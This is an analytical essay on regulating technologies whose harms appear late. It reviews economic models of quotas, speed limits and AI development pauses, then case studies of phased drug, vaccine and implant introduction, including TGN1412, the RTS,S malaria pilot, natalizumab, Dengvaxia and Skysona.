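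The test is useful only if the regulator can act on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator either allows or forbids release at the start. That assumption seems too strong for a staged release, because in Gans's irreversible case a warning still protects everyone who has not yet adopted.

### Quotas and speed limits

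Unlike the models so far, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) does not assume that the regulator knows how information arrives. A firm develops a technology step by step, learns privately about its harms and benefits, and decides when to stop. Given the same information, the firm would always go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

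One such rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on additional development, and a hard quota. Below the quota, the firm is free to respond to bad news. Because the firm is keener to continue than the regulator, the regulator would also want to stop whenever the firm does. The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the firm is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, holding the same belief, would stop. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, society's loss has no upper limit, because in the worst case the firm sees no disaster, stays just hopeful enough to take the next step, and keeps going. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this a natural pattern for harms that come in rare, extreme events, such as a pandemic. If the regulator also learns, the quota should move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

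In the 2024 model, information depends on how far development has gone, not on how much time has passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by doing, as deployment rises, and learning by waiting, as time passes. The firm chooses a level of deployment at each date and can never lower it. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, a maximum level for each date that changes as the regulator learns more. The firm pays nothing below the limit and may not exceed it.

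Their first theorem is that this rule gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn, and across firms that bear less of the harm or get more of the gain than society does. The regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. No rule can do better when the firm knows no more than the regulator. A firm that knows more may go slower than the limit, but only when it sees enough value in holding back. Society also benefits from that delay, because it has more to lose from harm, or less to gain from speed, than the firm does.

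The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the rule. A regulator might announce a strict policy and later prefer another, and a firm that expects this may change its behaviour to influence the new policy. When the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Neither theorem determines how high the limit should be. To calculate that, a regulator would have to put values on the benefits and harms, and judge what each combination of scale and time is likely to reveal.

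### What long latency changes

The longer a harm takes to appear, the less reassuring its absence in the early years is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ten years without a disaster lower the probability of one from 20% to 13%. If no harm could appear within ten years of first use, the probability should still be 20%, and a planner who treated those years as evidence of safety would expand too early.

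Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the short-run harm seen in a beta test equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so the test is right on average. But if the harm has a long latency, the early figure is always too low. Their two-stage rule can then work only if the first stage lasts longer than the latency.

Gans's case for speed depends on a warning arriving before the next decision. Suppose adoption is reversible, b, d and δ are as before, and the planner puts the probability of harm at 35%. Each period of full use then has an expected loss of 0.4, which the planner hopes to recover in one period of informed use after the warning is due. The table shows the expected total if the warning takes one period or two. The last plan assumes, as above, that exposing 1% of users gives a 95% chance of a warning if the technology is harmful.

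| Plan | Warning takes one period | Warning takes two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Full use throughout, unless a warning comes | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Full use for one period, then none until the warning is due | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1% of users for one period, then none until the warning is due | 0.53 | 0.48 |

With the longer latency, continuing at full scale produces a loss instead of a gain. Starting with a small group loses much less, because very few people are exposed before the harm appears.

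An optimistic planner who can undo adoption has no such reason to wait. If b is greater than μd, each period of use is worth having on average, however late the warning comes. Starting with a small group and then waiting therefore makes sense only if the planner is pessimistic about the product or if stopping cannot undo the damage. Late harm often cannot be undone, because withdrawing a drug does not prevent the cases that past use will still cause. If the resulting illness lasts for years, Gans's irreversible case fits better, even though sales can stop.

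Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 speed-limit model fits late harm best. They note that some side effects become visible only after enough time, so having many users over a long period may reveal more than scale and time do separately. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 people and takes two years to appear, a month of use by millions and three years of use by 100 would probably miss it, even with the results combined. Three years of use by a few thousand would probably reveal it.

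Koh and Sanguanmoo also write that the pause on large AI experiments proposed in a 2023 open letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That record is better evidence about harms that appear within three years than about harms that take longer.

Waiting can carry its own risks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a response to recent proposals for pacing AI development, distinguishes the danger of moving to a stronger AI model from the danger of keeping the current one in use. A pause stops the first danger, but the second builds up every month. Similarly, risk builds up for a leading cohort that stays on a drug while everyone else waits.

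In Gan's model, a pause is worthwhile when the developer uses it for safety research that also protects against later models. One illustrative policy does this research first and then develops at the usual pace. It leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Those figures assume that safety research reaches a minimum level of productivity, which nobody has measured. If the research is too unproductive, no policy can both cap the monthly risk and keep the delay within a fixed limit.

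### The numbers and the power to enforce them

The recommended speeds are sensitive to guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% starting probability by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Under their formula, halving that probability to 10% moves the first sectors' switch from about year 18 to about year 12, and full adoption from about year 43 to about year 32. They also assume a planner who cares only about average outcomes, and acknowledge that risk aversion could greatly change the balance.

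The models also assume that the regulator can enforce the chosen level of use. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner decides which sectors adopt, and Gans's planner picks x directly. Guerreiro and colleagues let the regulator order a complete withdrawal. Koh and Sanguanmoo model the speed limit as an infinite penalty, so no firm breaks it. They leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it.

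A cap on use loses much of its value if use spreads beyond it. In the table, the small-group plan is worth 0.48 when the warning takes two periods. If use reaches 30% of the full level in both periods despite the cap, the value falls to 0.30, even if the wider use makes a warning certain. The models cannot show how likely such spread is or whether a regulator has the legal power to set a cap. Neither conditional approval nor a REMS provides a cap.

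## Trials and pilot programmes that cap exposure

Clinical trials cap the number of people exposed to a drug, and developers usually raise the cap in phases. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit and common side effects in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, and regulators rely mainly on these results when they decide on approval. Phase 4 studies follow patients after the drug goes on sale.

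The malaria vaccine RTS,S went through an unusually long series of steps. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* describes a 1997 experiment with seven volunteers and a field trial in 300 Gambian men a year later. Researchers then tested the vaccine in children, starting with 6–11-year-olds and leaving infants until last because they worried about side effects. More than 15,000 children joined the phase 3 trial, and nearly 1.3 million received the vaccine in a pilot programme that began in 2019.

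### Dosing one volunteer first

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune disease, within minutes of each other. All six became severely ill as their immune cells released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines. Some suffered permanent injury, according to *Living in LALA land?*, an article on antibody engineering. The animal studies had given little warning, though *TGN1412*, an account of the drug's development, notes that monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution. The investigators had set the first dose as a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless in animals, but it was still far too high.

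The cap limited the harm to six people, and spacing the doses could have limited it further. If the first symptoms take an hour to appear and staff dose a volunteer every ten minutes, all six will have had the drug before the first one feels ill. With a day's wait after the first dose, only one would have had it.

An expert group chaired by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations considerably influenced later first-in-human trials. These trials now commonly use sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug and staff watch them for a set period before dosing the others.

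Sentinel dosing works only if the harm appears within the interval between doses. A day's wait gives no protection against a reaction that takes a week to appear. If the harm took three years to appear, dosing six people one at a time would mean waiting 15 years to give the last dose. The harm must also be very common, since a reaction that affects one person in six usually won't occur in the sentinel. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so a single volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger.

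### What a standard drug programme can miss

For a drug meant for long-term use, the number of people under observation falls sharply as follow-up gets longer. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the European text of the international guideline on trial size, gives an expected total of about 1,500 people, with 300–600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The total of 1,000 given earlier is a lower minimum that researchers have used to check medicines against the guideline. The agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page gives the version in force and mentions no revision.

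The table shows what a programme of this size could detect if a harm always took the stated time to appear. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Harm appears after | People followed long enough | Chance of at least one case if the harm affects 1 in 100 | Chance if it affects 1 in 1,000 | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | 1,500 | over 99.9% | 78% | 1 in 500 |
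| 5 months | 600 | 99.8% | 45% | 1 in 200 |
| 5 months | 300 | 95% | 26% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 months | 100 | 63% | 10% | 1 in 33 |
| 18 months | 0 | 0% | 0% | none |

A programme can therefore meet the guideline and still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 100 patients after ten months. The guideline's rationale is that most reactions seem to begin in the first few months of treatment, though it describes the information on timing as incomplete. It calls for a larger or longer programme when animal studies, related drugs or the drug's own properties suggest a late harm. Otherwise, the standard numbers apply. Europe allowed companies to supply the one-year data after approval, while the United States and Japan required them beforehand.

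If the harm is a common illness, as in the earlier example of heart attacks, a few extra cases look like chance. A placebo group shows how many cases occur without the drug, but it has to be large. If 1% of patients would develop kidney stones within six months anyway and the drug doubles that to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

A trial against another active drug does not directly measure that background rate, and without any comparison group it is even harder to tell what caused a case. According to the guideline, longer studies often have no concurrent comparison group, so the comparison is often missing in the months when a late harm would first appear.

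### The malaria vaccine pilot

The RTS,S pilot kept a comparison group for nearly four years. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* describes three worrying results from the phase 3 trial that led to the pilot. Researchers had divided children aged 5–17 months equally among two vaccine schedules and a control vaccine. The two vaccine groups had 11 and 10 cases of meningitis, and the control group had one. The vaccine groups also had 19 and 24 cases of cerebral malaria, compared with 10 in the control group. Among girls of all ages in the trial, 2.4% of those who received RTS,S died, compared with 1.3% of the controls.

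If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, the control group would have so small a share of the cases by chance in only about one trial in 600. But researchers had checked many outcomes, so one odd result was not surprising. They also looked at cerebral malaria and deaths by sex only after the trial. The excess of meningitis and cerebral malaria did not appear in the younger infants. Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024) add in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* that the cases did not cluster around the time of vaccination and that pooled data from earlier trials showed no such pattern.

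In 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a large pilot of the malaria vaccine before general use, partly to find out whether families would return for all four doses. Health ministries in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. They randomly assigned 79 areas to start vaccinating in 2019 and the other 79 to start later. To keep the two groups similar, statisticians first listed allocations that balanced factors such as malaria prevalence and vaccination rates. A community representative in each country then picked one at random.

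The areas that waited served as the comparison group. Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme*, explain why ordinary reports from doctors would not have been enough. A doctor who sees meningitis several months after a vaccination is unlikely to connect the two. Reports could also overstate the risk, because children received most RTS,S doses at ages when they got no other vaccine. An unrelated illness at that age might be reported where RTS,S was in use but not elsewhere. The evaluation therefore counted every relevant hospital admission and death in both sets of areas, whether or not anyone blamed the vaccine.

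In the first two years, 2,386 children old enough for the vaccine died from causes other than injury in the vaccinating areas, and 2,362 in the comparison areas. To adjust for differences between the areas, the evaluation also used deaths among children too young or too old for the vaccine, of which there were 4,419 in the vaccinating areas and 4,031 in the others. Dividing 2,386/4,419 by 2,362/4,031 gives 0.92, so deaths in the vaccine's age group were about 8% lower than expected. The published estimate, which weights the three countries separately, is 0.93.

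The next table gives the same kind of ratio for the three safety concerns, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two sets of areas. The later figures come from Milligan and Fogelson (2024), *Statistical report, RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine Pilot Evaluation*.

| Concern | Phase 3 trial | Pilot at 24 months | Pilot at 46 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 21 cases in two vaccine groups, 1 in the control group | 0.63 (0.22–1.79) | 0.98 (0.63–1.52) |
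| Cerebral malaria | 43 cases in two vaccine groups, 10 in the control group | 1.03 (0.61–1.74) | 0.94 (0.63–1.39) |
| Deaths among girls, relative to boys in the pilot | 2.4% of vaccinated girls, 1.3% of controls | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) | 1.04 (0.93–1.15) |

By April 2021, 652,673 children had received a first dose, and none of the three concerns had reappeared. Because some children in the vaccinating areas never received the vaccine, area-wide rates would understate any harm. If a vaccine doubles a risk and 70% of children receive it, the rate in the area rises by only 70%. The evidence was weakest for cerebral malaria. After 24 months the interval still included a rise of 74%, and Asante and colleagues acknowledge that they could not exclude the excess seen in the trial. By 46 months the upper limit had fallen to 39%.

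WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021, based on the pilot's 24-month results. A 2019 framework allowed a recommendation at that stage if the safety concerns were resolved and the vaccine appeared beneficial, and the recommendation could be adjusted after the final results. The comparison areas started vaccinating only between November 2022 and March 2023. The children vaccinated in the pilot were therefore ahead of later recipients, and were still under observation while other countries prepared to use the vaccine.

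The main evaluation was designed to test for harms that researchers already suspected. The manufacturer, GSK, ran a separate study that enrolled about 45,000 children after vaccination began, roughly half of them in vaccinating areas. It followed them with ten home visits over about four years and covered a list of rare conditions, as well as any illness that led to hospital or death. Neither study could detect a harm that appears at age ten. A later comparison is still possible, at least in Ghana, because children who were already a year old when their area began vaccinating were too old to start the course. The Philippine campaign with the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, by contrast, had no randomly chosen comparison areas.

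The cap also did not fully hold, as some parents travelled from other districts to get their children a dose, according to Works in Progress. IFLScience's *African Malaria Vaccine Study Conducted by WHO Considered Serious Breach* reports that bioethicists, in an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, said the pilot did not adequately tell parents that their children were part of a study.

### What the delay cost

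WHO recommended wide use of the malaria vaccine six years after it recommended a pilot. Scientific American's *World's First Malaria Vaccine Delayed as WHO Experts Urge Caution* had predicted a delay of three to five years. No child in the pilot received a dose for the first three and a half years, because organisers were still raising money and hiring staff. That part of the delay revealed nothing about late harm. GSK, which had been preparing to produce the vaccine, put manufacturing on hold.

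Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* cites a 2020 estimate that the vaccine could save 14,000–51,000 young children a year. Six years at that rate comes to 84,000–306,000 deaths, but this overstates the deaths attributable to the pilot because production and funding would have taken time to build up anyway. Even after WHO's approval, Asante and colleagues expected supply to fall far short of demand for another four to six years.

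The harm to the comparison areas was easier to measure. Medical Brief's *Malaria mortality slashed in African children after vaccine* reprints the summary of the final results, which Mwapasa and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Over 46 months, deaths among children old enough for three doses were 13% lower in the vaccine areas than in the comparison areas. The comparison areas recorded 6,152 deaths in that group, so the same reduction there would have prevented about 800 deaths.

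The estimated benefit has to be weighed against the deaths that would have followed if the excess among girls, 1.1 extra deaths per 100, had been real. Malaria vaccine programmes now aim to reach more than 10 million children a year, according to *Expert comment* from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. If half are girls, the same excess would mean about 55,000 deaths among each year's children. Even a one-in-four chance that it was real would give an expected loss of nearly 14,000 lives, about the low end of the estimated benefit. The comparison is crude, but it makes the decision to check look reasonable. The Gavi article reports that most researchers now agree the extra study was warranted. The stronger complaint is that it took years to prepare.

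### Early markers and hip implants

Researchers in the malaria pilot had to wait for the harms themselves, but surgeons can sometimes measure an early sign of failure in artificial joints. An artificial hip may slowly work loose from the bone until the patient needs another operation. National registries identify bad designs by counting these repeat operations, but Kendrick (2016), in *CORR Insights*, points out that surgeons may have implanted tens of thousands of the faulty joints by the time the pattern is clear.

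Radiostereometric analysis (RSA), which Göran Selvik introduced in 1974, detects movement of a joint implant long before the joint fails. Surgeons put tiny metal beads in the surrounding bone. Researchers then take X-rays from two angles, repeat them over months or years, and calculate the implant's movement to within a fraction of a millimetre.

This is possible because implants loosen gradually. *The power of registries and radiostereometric analysis (RSA)* (2025) recounts that surgeons once compared loosening to breaking through ice, and only later realised that a sudden injury was not the cause. If an implant stayed firm for ten years and then gave way in a day, an X-ray at two years would show no loosening.

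An early marker can reveal a bad design sooner and with fewer patients. Suppose the number of implants doubles every two years and a bad design takes ten years to fail. By the earlier formula, 32 patients will have received implants that are going to fail by the time the first failure occurs. If movement of the implant reveals the problem after two years, the number is two. Movement can also be measured in every patient, whereas only a few have a repeat operation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat operations from 5% to 10%, researchers need about 430 patients with each design. For the same chance of detecting a difference in average movement of one standard deviation (the normal spread between patients), they need about 17 with each design.

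In phased introduction, a new implant design goes first to a small group of patients, whose implants researchers measure with radiostereometric analysis (RSA), then to several hospitals, and then into general use, where registries track it. Valstar, Kaptein and Nelissen (2012), in *Radiostereometry and new prostheses*, argue for such a system and cite the failures of Boneloc bone cement and the Capital hip. Surgeons had proposed phased introduction more than 25 years earlier, yet companies still introduced new implants much as they had 20 years before. RSA takes a lot of work, and Röhrl (2020), in *Great balls on fire*, notes that companies are reluctant to make implants with the marker beads that some studies need.

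Some implants shift slightly and then settle, so early movement can be a false alarm. *Tibial migration of a novel cementless total knee arthroplasty*, a study of a new knee implant, therefore looked for early movement followed by stability and treated continuing movement as the sign of later failure.

A marker can also miss a harm completely. The *Guideline for RSA and CT-RSA implant migration measurements* describes attachment to the bone as only one aspect of an implant's performance. During the 2000s, surgeons widely adopted hips in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. In some patients the surfaces shed metal debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled one of these hips, the ASR, in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. An implant can release debris while it is still firmly attached, so a good result for movement is weak evidence that a design is free of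 this danger. If half of all failing designs fail by loosening, and measuring early movement identifies 90% of those, 55% of failing designs still pass the first stage.

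## Three medicines with delayed harm: natalizumab, Dengvaxia and Skysona

Researchers in the malaria vaccine pilot looked for suspected harms before wide use and did not find them. However, natalizumab, the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia and the gene therapy Skysona caused serious harm, much of it years after treatment began. In each case the first evidence came from trial participants, who had started treatment well before ordinary patients. How much this warning helped depended on how many other people had already been treated and whether stopping treatment could still protect them.

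### Natalizumab, 2004–2006

Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they would otherwise cause the damage of multiple sclerosis (MS). Honce, Nagae and Nyberg (2015), in *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, cite trials in which the drug reduced relapses by up to 68%. But the same immune cells help control the JC virus, which up to 80% of people carry, usually without symptoms. If the virus becomes active in the brain, it can cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the disease in the FDA's 2005 advisory. About 22% of natalizumab patients with PML die, and most survivors have moderate or severe disability six months after diagnosis.

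The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, applied for approval in May 2004 after five phase 3 studies with about 4,000 patients. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a set of slides by FDA officials Jones and Katz, reports that about 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more when the FDA approved it on 23 November 2004. None had developed PML. The group was 11 times as large as the international guideline requires. The overall risk of PML later proved to be about 4 in 1,000. At that rate, a group of 1,100 patients followed for long enough would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one case.

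The company reported the first PML cases within weeks of approval. The two MS patients in the FDA's advisory had taken natalizumab for more than two years, combined with another immune drug, interferon beta-1a. A third patient, who had Crohn's disease, developed PML after only eight doses over about seven months. In February 2005 the company suspended sales, and the FDA halted all trials. By then about 7,000 patients outside the trials had started the drug. The company searched its trial records for missed cases and found no more.

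Sales of natalizumab stopped for about 16 months. In March 2006 an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back because it was so effective against relapses. On 5 June 2006 the FDA allowed sales to resume for patients who had not responded well to other MS treatments or could not tolerate them (*Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information*, 2008). Patients were to take it without other drugs that act on the immune system, and only through a restricted programme called TOUCH.

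### How TOUCH works

Under TOUCH, the doctor and the patient both enrol, and the doctor confirms the diagnosis. The drug goes only to authorised infusion sites with trained staff. Patients have an infusion every four weeks. Before each one, staff give the patient a written guide to the risks and complete a checklist. If any answer raises a concern, they must withhold the drug until the prescriber permits that infusion. The site then returns the checklist to the company, which, with some exceptions, sends no more of the drug for that patient until the checklist arrives. The doctor also has to renew the authorisation every six months.

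TOUCH registers every US patient who takes natalizumab, but it does not limit how many people take the drug or for how long. By August 2008, about 39,000 people worldwide had taken it, 12,000 of them for at least a year. Two new cases of PML had just appeared in Europe, both in patients taking natalizumab alone. Earlier cases in MS patients had all involved a second immune drug, so the new ones showed that avoiding such combinations was not enough to prevent PML.

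### The 2009 estimate and what followed

In 2009 Practical Neurology reported a talk by Carmen Bozic, Biogen Idec's head of drug safety, who put the risk of PML with natalizumab at about 0.12 per 1,000, down from an earlier estimate of 1 per 1,000. She based this on six cases among about 52,000 patients. By 2015 the estimate was 3.96 per 1,000, 33 times the 2009 figure. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* (Vivekanandan, Abubacker and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar 4.08 per 1,000.

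Of the 52,000 patients in the 2009 count, just under 25,000 had taken natalizumab for a year and only 6,800 for two years. The other 87% were included in the denominator even though they had not yet reached the stage of treatment when most cases occur. The estimate was correct for what had happened so far, but it was a very poor forecast for anyone planning to stay on the drug, and the earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 had been closer.

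| Date | People treated | PML cases | Cases per 1,000 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 | 52,000 | 6 | 0.12 |
| January 2010 | 66,000 | 31 | 0.47 |
| Mid-2015 | 134,800 | 566 | 4.2 |

The UK medicines regulator's bulletin *Natalizumab (Tysabri▼)* (2010) reported that 23 of the 31 patients who had developed PML by January 2010 had taken the drug for two years or more. Among all patients treated for that long, the rate of PML was one to two per 1,000. The bulletin described the risk beyond three years as unknown. Cases reached 372 by June 2013 and 566 by June 2015. From January 2010 to mid-2015, cases rose eighteenfold while the number of people treated only doubled. The main reason was probably that many more patients had been on the drug for years, though doctors may also have become better at recognising PML.

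### Sorting patients by risk

Jones and Katz write that "complete" follow-up revealed two risk factors, long treatment and earlier use of immunosuppressants. In 2012 the FDA approved a blood test for a third, antibodies to the JC virus. Honce and colleagues give an estimated risk below 0.11 per 1,000 for patients who test negative, and 5.55 per 1,000 for those who test positive and have no other risk factor. The risk is 13 per 1,000 for patients who test positive, have taken natalizumab for more than four years and have used immunosuppressants before. The average of 4 per 1,000 therefore combined groups whose risks differed about 100-fold.

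Doctors could now advise many patients to continue and others to consider stopping, but TOUCH did not require the test. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* (Avasarala, 2016), a commentary by an MS specialist, called this a fundamental flaw. The programme's six-monthly form asked for the patient's antibody status, yet a doctor who had never ordered the test could still continue treatment. By March 2016 there were 635 confirmed cases of PML in MS patients, and Avasarala did not know whether any of them were in patients who had not been tested. There is still a strong argument for requiring the test, because it is simple and the difference in risk is so large.

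Data from the register later suggested that spacing out infusions could also reduce the risk. In *Reduced Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) with Natalizumab Extended Interval Dosing*, Zhovtis Ryerson, Foley and colleagues used TOUCH data up to June 2023 to compare antibody-positive patients who had infusions every four weeks with those who waited longer. In the main analysis, patients on the longer schedule averaged about 37 days between infusions instead of 30, and their risk of PML was 87% lower. Two other ways of defining the longer schedule gave reductions of 81% and 97%. The study did not randomly assign patients to schedules, and several of the researchers worked for Biogen.

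It is much harder to tell whether TOUCH itself prevented harm. Jones and Katz end their slides with the question "Does it really help?" The 2008 figures are only weak evidence that it did. Both new cases occurred in Europe, although about 7,500 of the 12,000 patients with a year or more of treatment were in the United States, but if the risk were the same everywhere, both cases would fall outside the United States about one time in seven by chance. The evidence that early detection helps is stronger. Honce and colleagues report higher survival and less disability among patients whose PML was found on a scan before symptoms began, although some of those patients may have had milder disease.

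A temporary two-year limit on treatment for everyone outside a leading cohort might have prevented some of the later cases. But it would have taken an effective drug away from thousands of people, and the MS would have returned in some of them. Honce and colleagues describe patients whose disease rebounded strongly after they stopped natalizumab. By 2010, doctors also knew that PML was possible and that the risk rose after two years. Most of the 566 patients therefore developed a known complication whose frequency regulators had underestimated, and a warning about an unknown harm would have come too late to help them.

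### Dengvaxia and the Philippine school programme

Dengue is a viral infection that mosquitoes spread. A second infection with a different type of the virus is more likely to be severe than the first. Sanofi Pasteur's Dengvaxia was the first licensed dengue vaccine. In children who have never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a silent first infection, so their first real infection can be as dangerous as a second one.

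The first two years of trial results gave little sign of this. WHO's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018) describes two trials in ten countries with more than 30,000 participants aged 2–16. Over 25 months, the vaccine reduced severe dengue by 93% among those aged nine and over. Later analysis suggested that it also reduced dengue cases in that period by about 39% among never-infected participants in this age group, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The effect reversed only in the third year.

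The first signal came in July 2015. CIDRAP's *Dengue vaccine may drop hospital risk in older kids but not younger* summarises results from the third year of the two large trials and from years three and four of a smaller one in Thailand. Among children under nine, the vaccinated group was 1.58 times as likely as the control group to be hospitalised with dengue (95% confidence interval 0.83–3.02). Among participants aged nine and older, the ratio was 0.50. In an accompanying editorial, the researcher Cameron Simmons thought the increase in younger children might be due to chance, or the vaccine might give some of them only brief immunity and then leave them more vulnerable.

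Sanofi Pasteur sought approval only for people aged nine and over, and the vaccine received its first licence in December 2015. The age limit excluded the group in which the signal had appeared. But young children might have been vulnerable either because of their age or because fewer of them had already had dengue. If the lack of prior infection was the reason, older children who had never had dengue would be at risk too. Researchers could not tell from the trials which explanation was right, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only 10–20% of participants.

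WHO's advisers acknowledged the gap in April 2016. They recommended considering the vaccine only in places where at least 70% of the target age group had already had dengue. The Philippines began a school programme that year in regions where dengue was common, aiming to reach about a million children aged nine and ten. Neither the age limit nor the choice of regions capped the number of children, and nobody tested them for past infection.

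On 29 November 2017, Sanofi Pasteur announced that it had found a way to infer which trial participants had been infected with dengue before vaccination. Researchers had stored blood taken from nearly all participants a month after the third dose, and a new test could largely distinguish antibodies produced by natural infection from those produced by the vaccine. The table gives WHO's figures for severe dengue over five years among participants aged nine and over.

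| Dengue before vaccination | Severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated | Severe cases per 1,000 unvaccinated | Effect of the vaccine per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 fewer |
| No | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 more |

The harm to never-infected children was statistically clear only when the analysis included all ages from two to 16. Their risk of severe dengue after vaccination was 2.87 times that of similar unvaccinated children (confidence interval 1.09–7.61). For those aged nine and over, the ratio was 2.44 (0.47–12.56). Severe dengue is rare, and even trials of this size had few cases among never-infected older children.

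By the time the Philippines suspended the programme, about 830,000 children had received at least one dose. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, assumed that 15% of them, or about 125,000, had never had dengue. Applying the trial results, they estimated that over five years the programme would prevent about 18 times as many hospital admissions as it caused, and about ten times as many severe cases.

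The second ratio follows roughly from the table. Of every 1,000 vaccinated children, 850 have already had dengue, and the vaccine prevents 0.85 × 3.8, or 3.2, severe cases among them. It causes 0.15 × 2.3, or 0.35, severe cases among the other 150. If only 70% had already had dengue, the ratio would fall to about four to one. At the trial rates, the whole programme would have prevented nearly 2,700 severe cases and caused about 290. Flasche and colleagues avoided such totals because hospital admission rates varied so much between trial sites. They also had to assume that one dose had the same effects as three, although about half of the children had received only one.

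The trial participants did serve as a leading cohort. The added risk becomes visible about two years after the first dose, and the company disclosed it less than two years after the school programme began, so most of the extra cases among the schoolchildren were still to come. But vaccination cannot be reversed, so although the warning protected children who had not yet been vaccinated, it could only prompt the others to seek care quickly if they fell ill.

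A cap on the number of children vaccinated would have limited the harm but might not have revealed it. If the Philippines had begun with 10,000 children, about 1,500 would have been at added risk, and three or four of them would have had a severe case because of the vaccine. Doctors could not have told those cases apart from ordinary dengue. Discovering the harm required a control group, long follow-up and stored blood. It might have been discovered sooner if blood had been taken from every trial participant before the first dose.

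Delay would also have been harmful, because on these estimates the programme prevented far more severe illness than it caused. A shorter programme, followed by vaccinating only people who had already been infected, could have kept most of the benefit. In April 2018, WHO's working group proposed screening for past infection, but no rapid test had yet been approved for this purpose. Flasche and colleagues write that the suspension also broke public trust in the vaccine and increased anxiety about vaccines in general, harms that the ratio of cases leaves out. Many people blamed the vaccine for any severe dengue in a vaccinated child, although by the model's estimate it would cause only about 28% of such cases.

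WHO also said the harm might partly reverse. In places where nearly everyone catches dengue at least twice, models predicted that vaccinated children would eventually avoid enough severe second infections to offset the early excess. This prediction was untested because no trial had followed never-infected children beyond five or six years.

### Skysona

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the white matter of boys' brains. Without treatment, 30–50% die within five years of diagnosis, and nearly all survivors are severely disabled. A transplant of blood stem cells from a donor can slow the disease, but at most 30% of boys have a matched sibling, and transplants from other donors are riskier. For Skysona, doctors collect the boy's own stem cells, and the manufacturer, bluebird bio, uses a modified virus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene.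 The boy then has chemotherapy to make room for the altered cells and receives them in a single infusion.

The virus inserts the gene at many places in the cells' DNA. If the gene lands in or near one that controls growth, the cell may start to multiply and eventually become a blood cancer. The FDA knew about this danger when it approved Skysona in September 2022. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, the FDA's account of its review, by Kwilas, reports that three of the 67 boys in the trials had developed blood cancer. Two of the cases appeared about one and two years after treatment, and the third appeared after about seven and a half years, in the first boy ever treated.

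Half of the boys had less than two years of follow-up, and 99% had less than seven and a half. In effect, the only boy researchers had followed that long had cancer. Kwilas therefore considered the true rate uncertain and expected that more cases might follow. All the boys had insertions in MECOM, a gene that appeared to have driven two of the three cancers, and many had a growing family of cells descended from one altered cell. The 2009 estimate for natalizumab had lacked this kind of warning about patients who had not yet had time to fall ill.

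The number of cancers rose as follow-up got longer. A bluebird bio presentation (2023) reported five boys with cancer by May 2023, and Healio's *Gene therapy benefits boys with rare brain disease* (2024) reported seven by October 2024. An FDA safety notice (2025) put the total at ten of 67, or 15%, by July 2025. The boys were diagnosed between 14 months and ten years after treatment. Nine of the ten had a donor transplant for the cancer, and one death was related to cancer treatment. The 15% may be too low, because most of the boys have not yet reached ten years after treatment.

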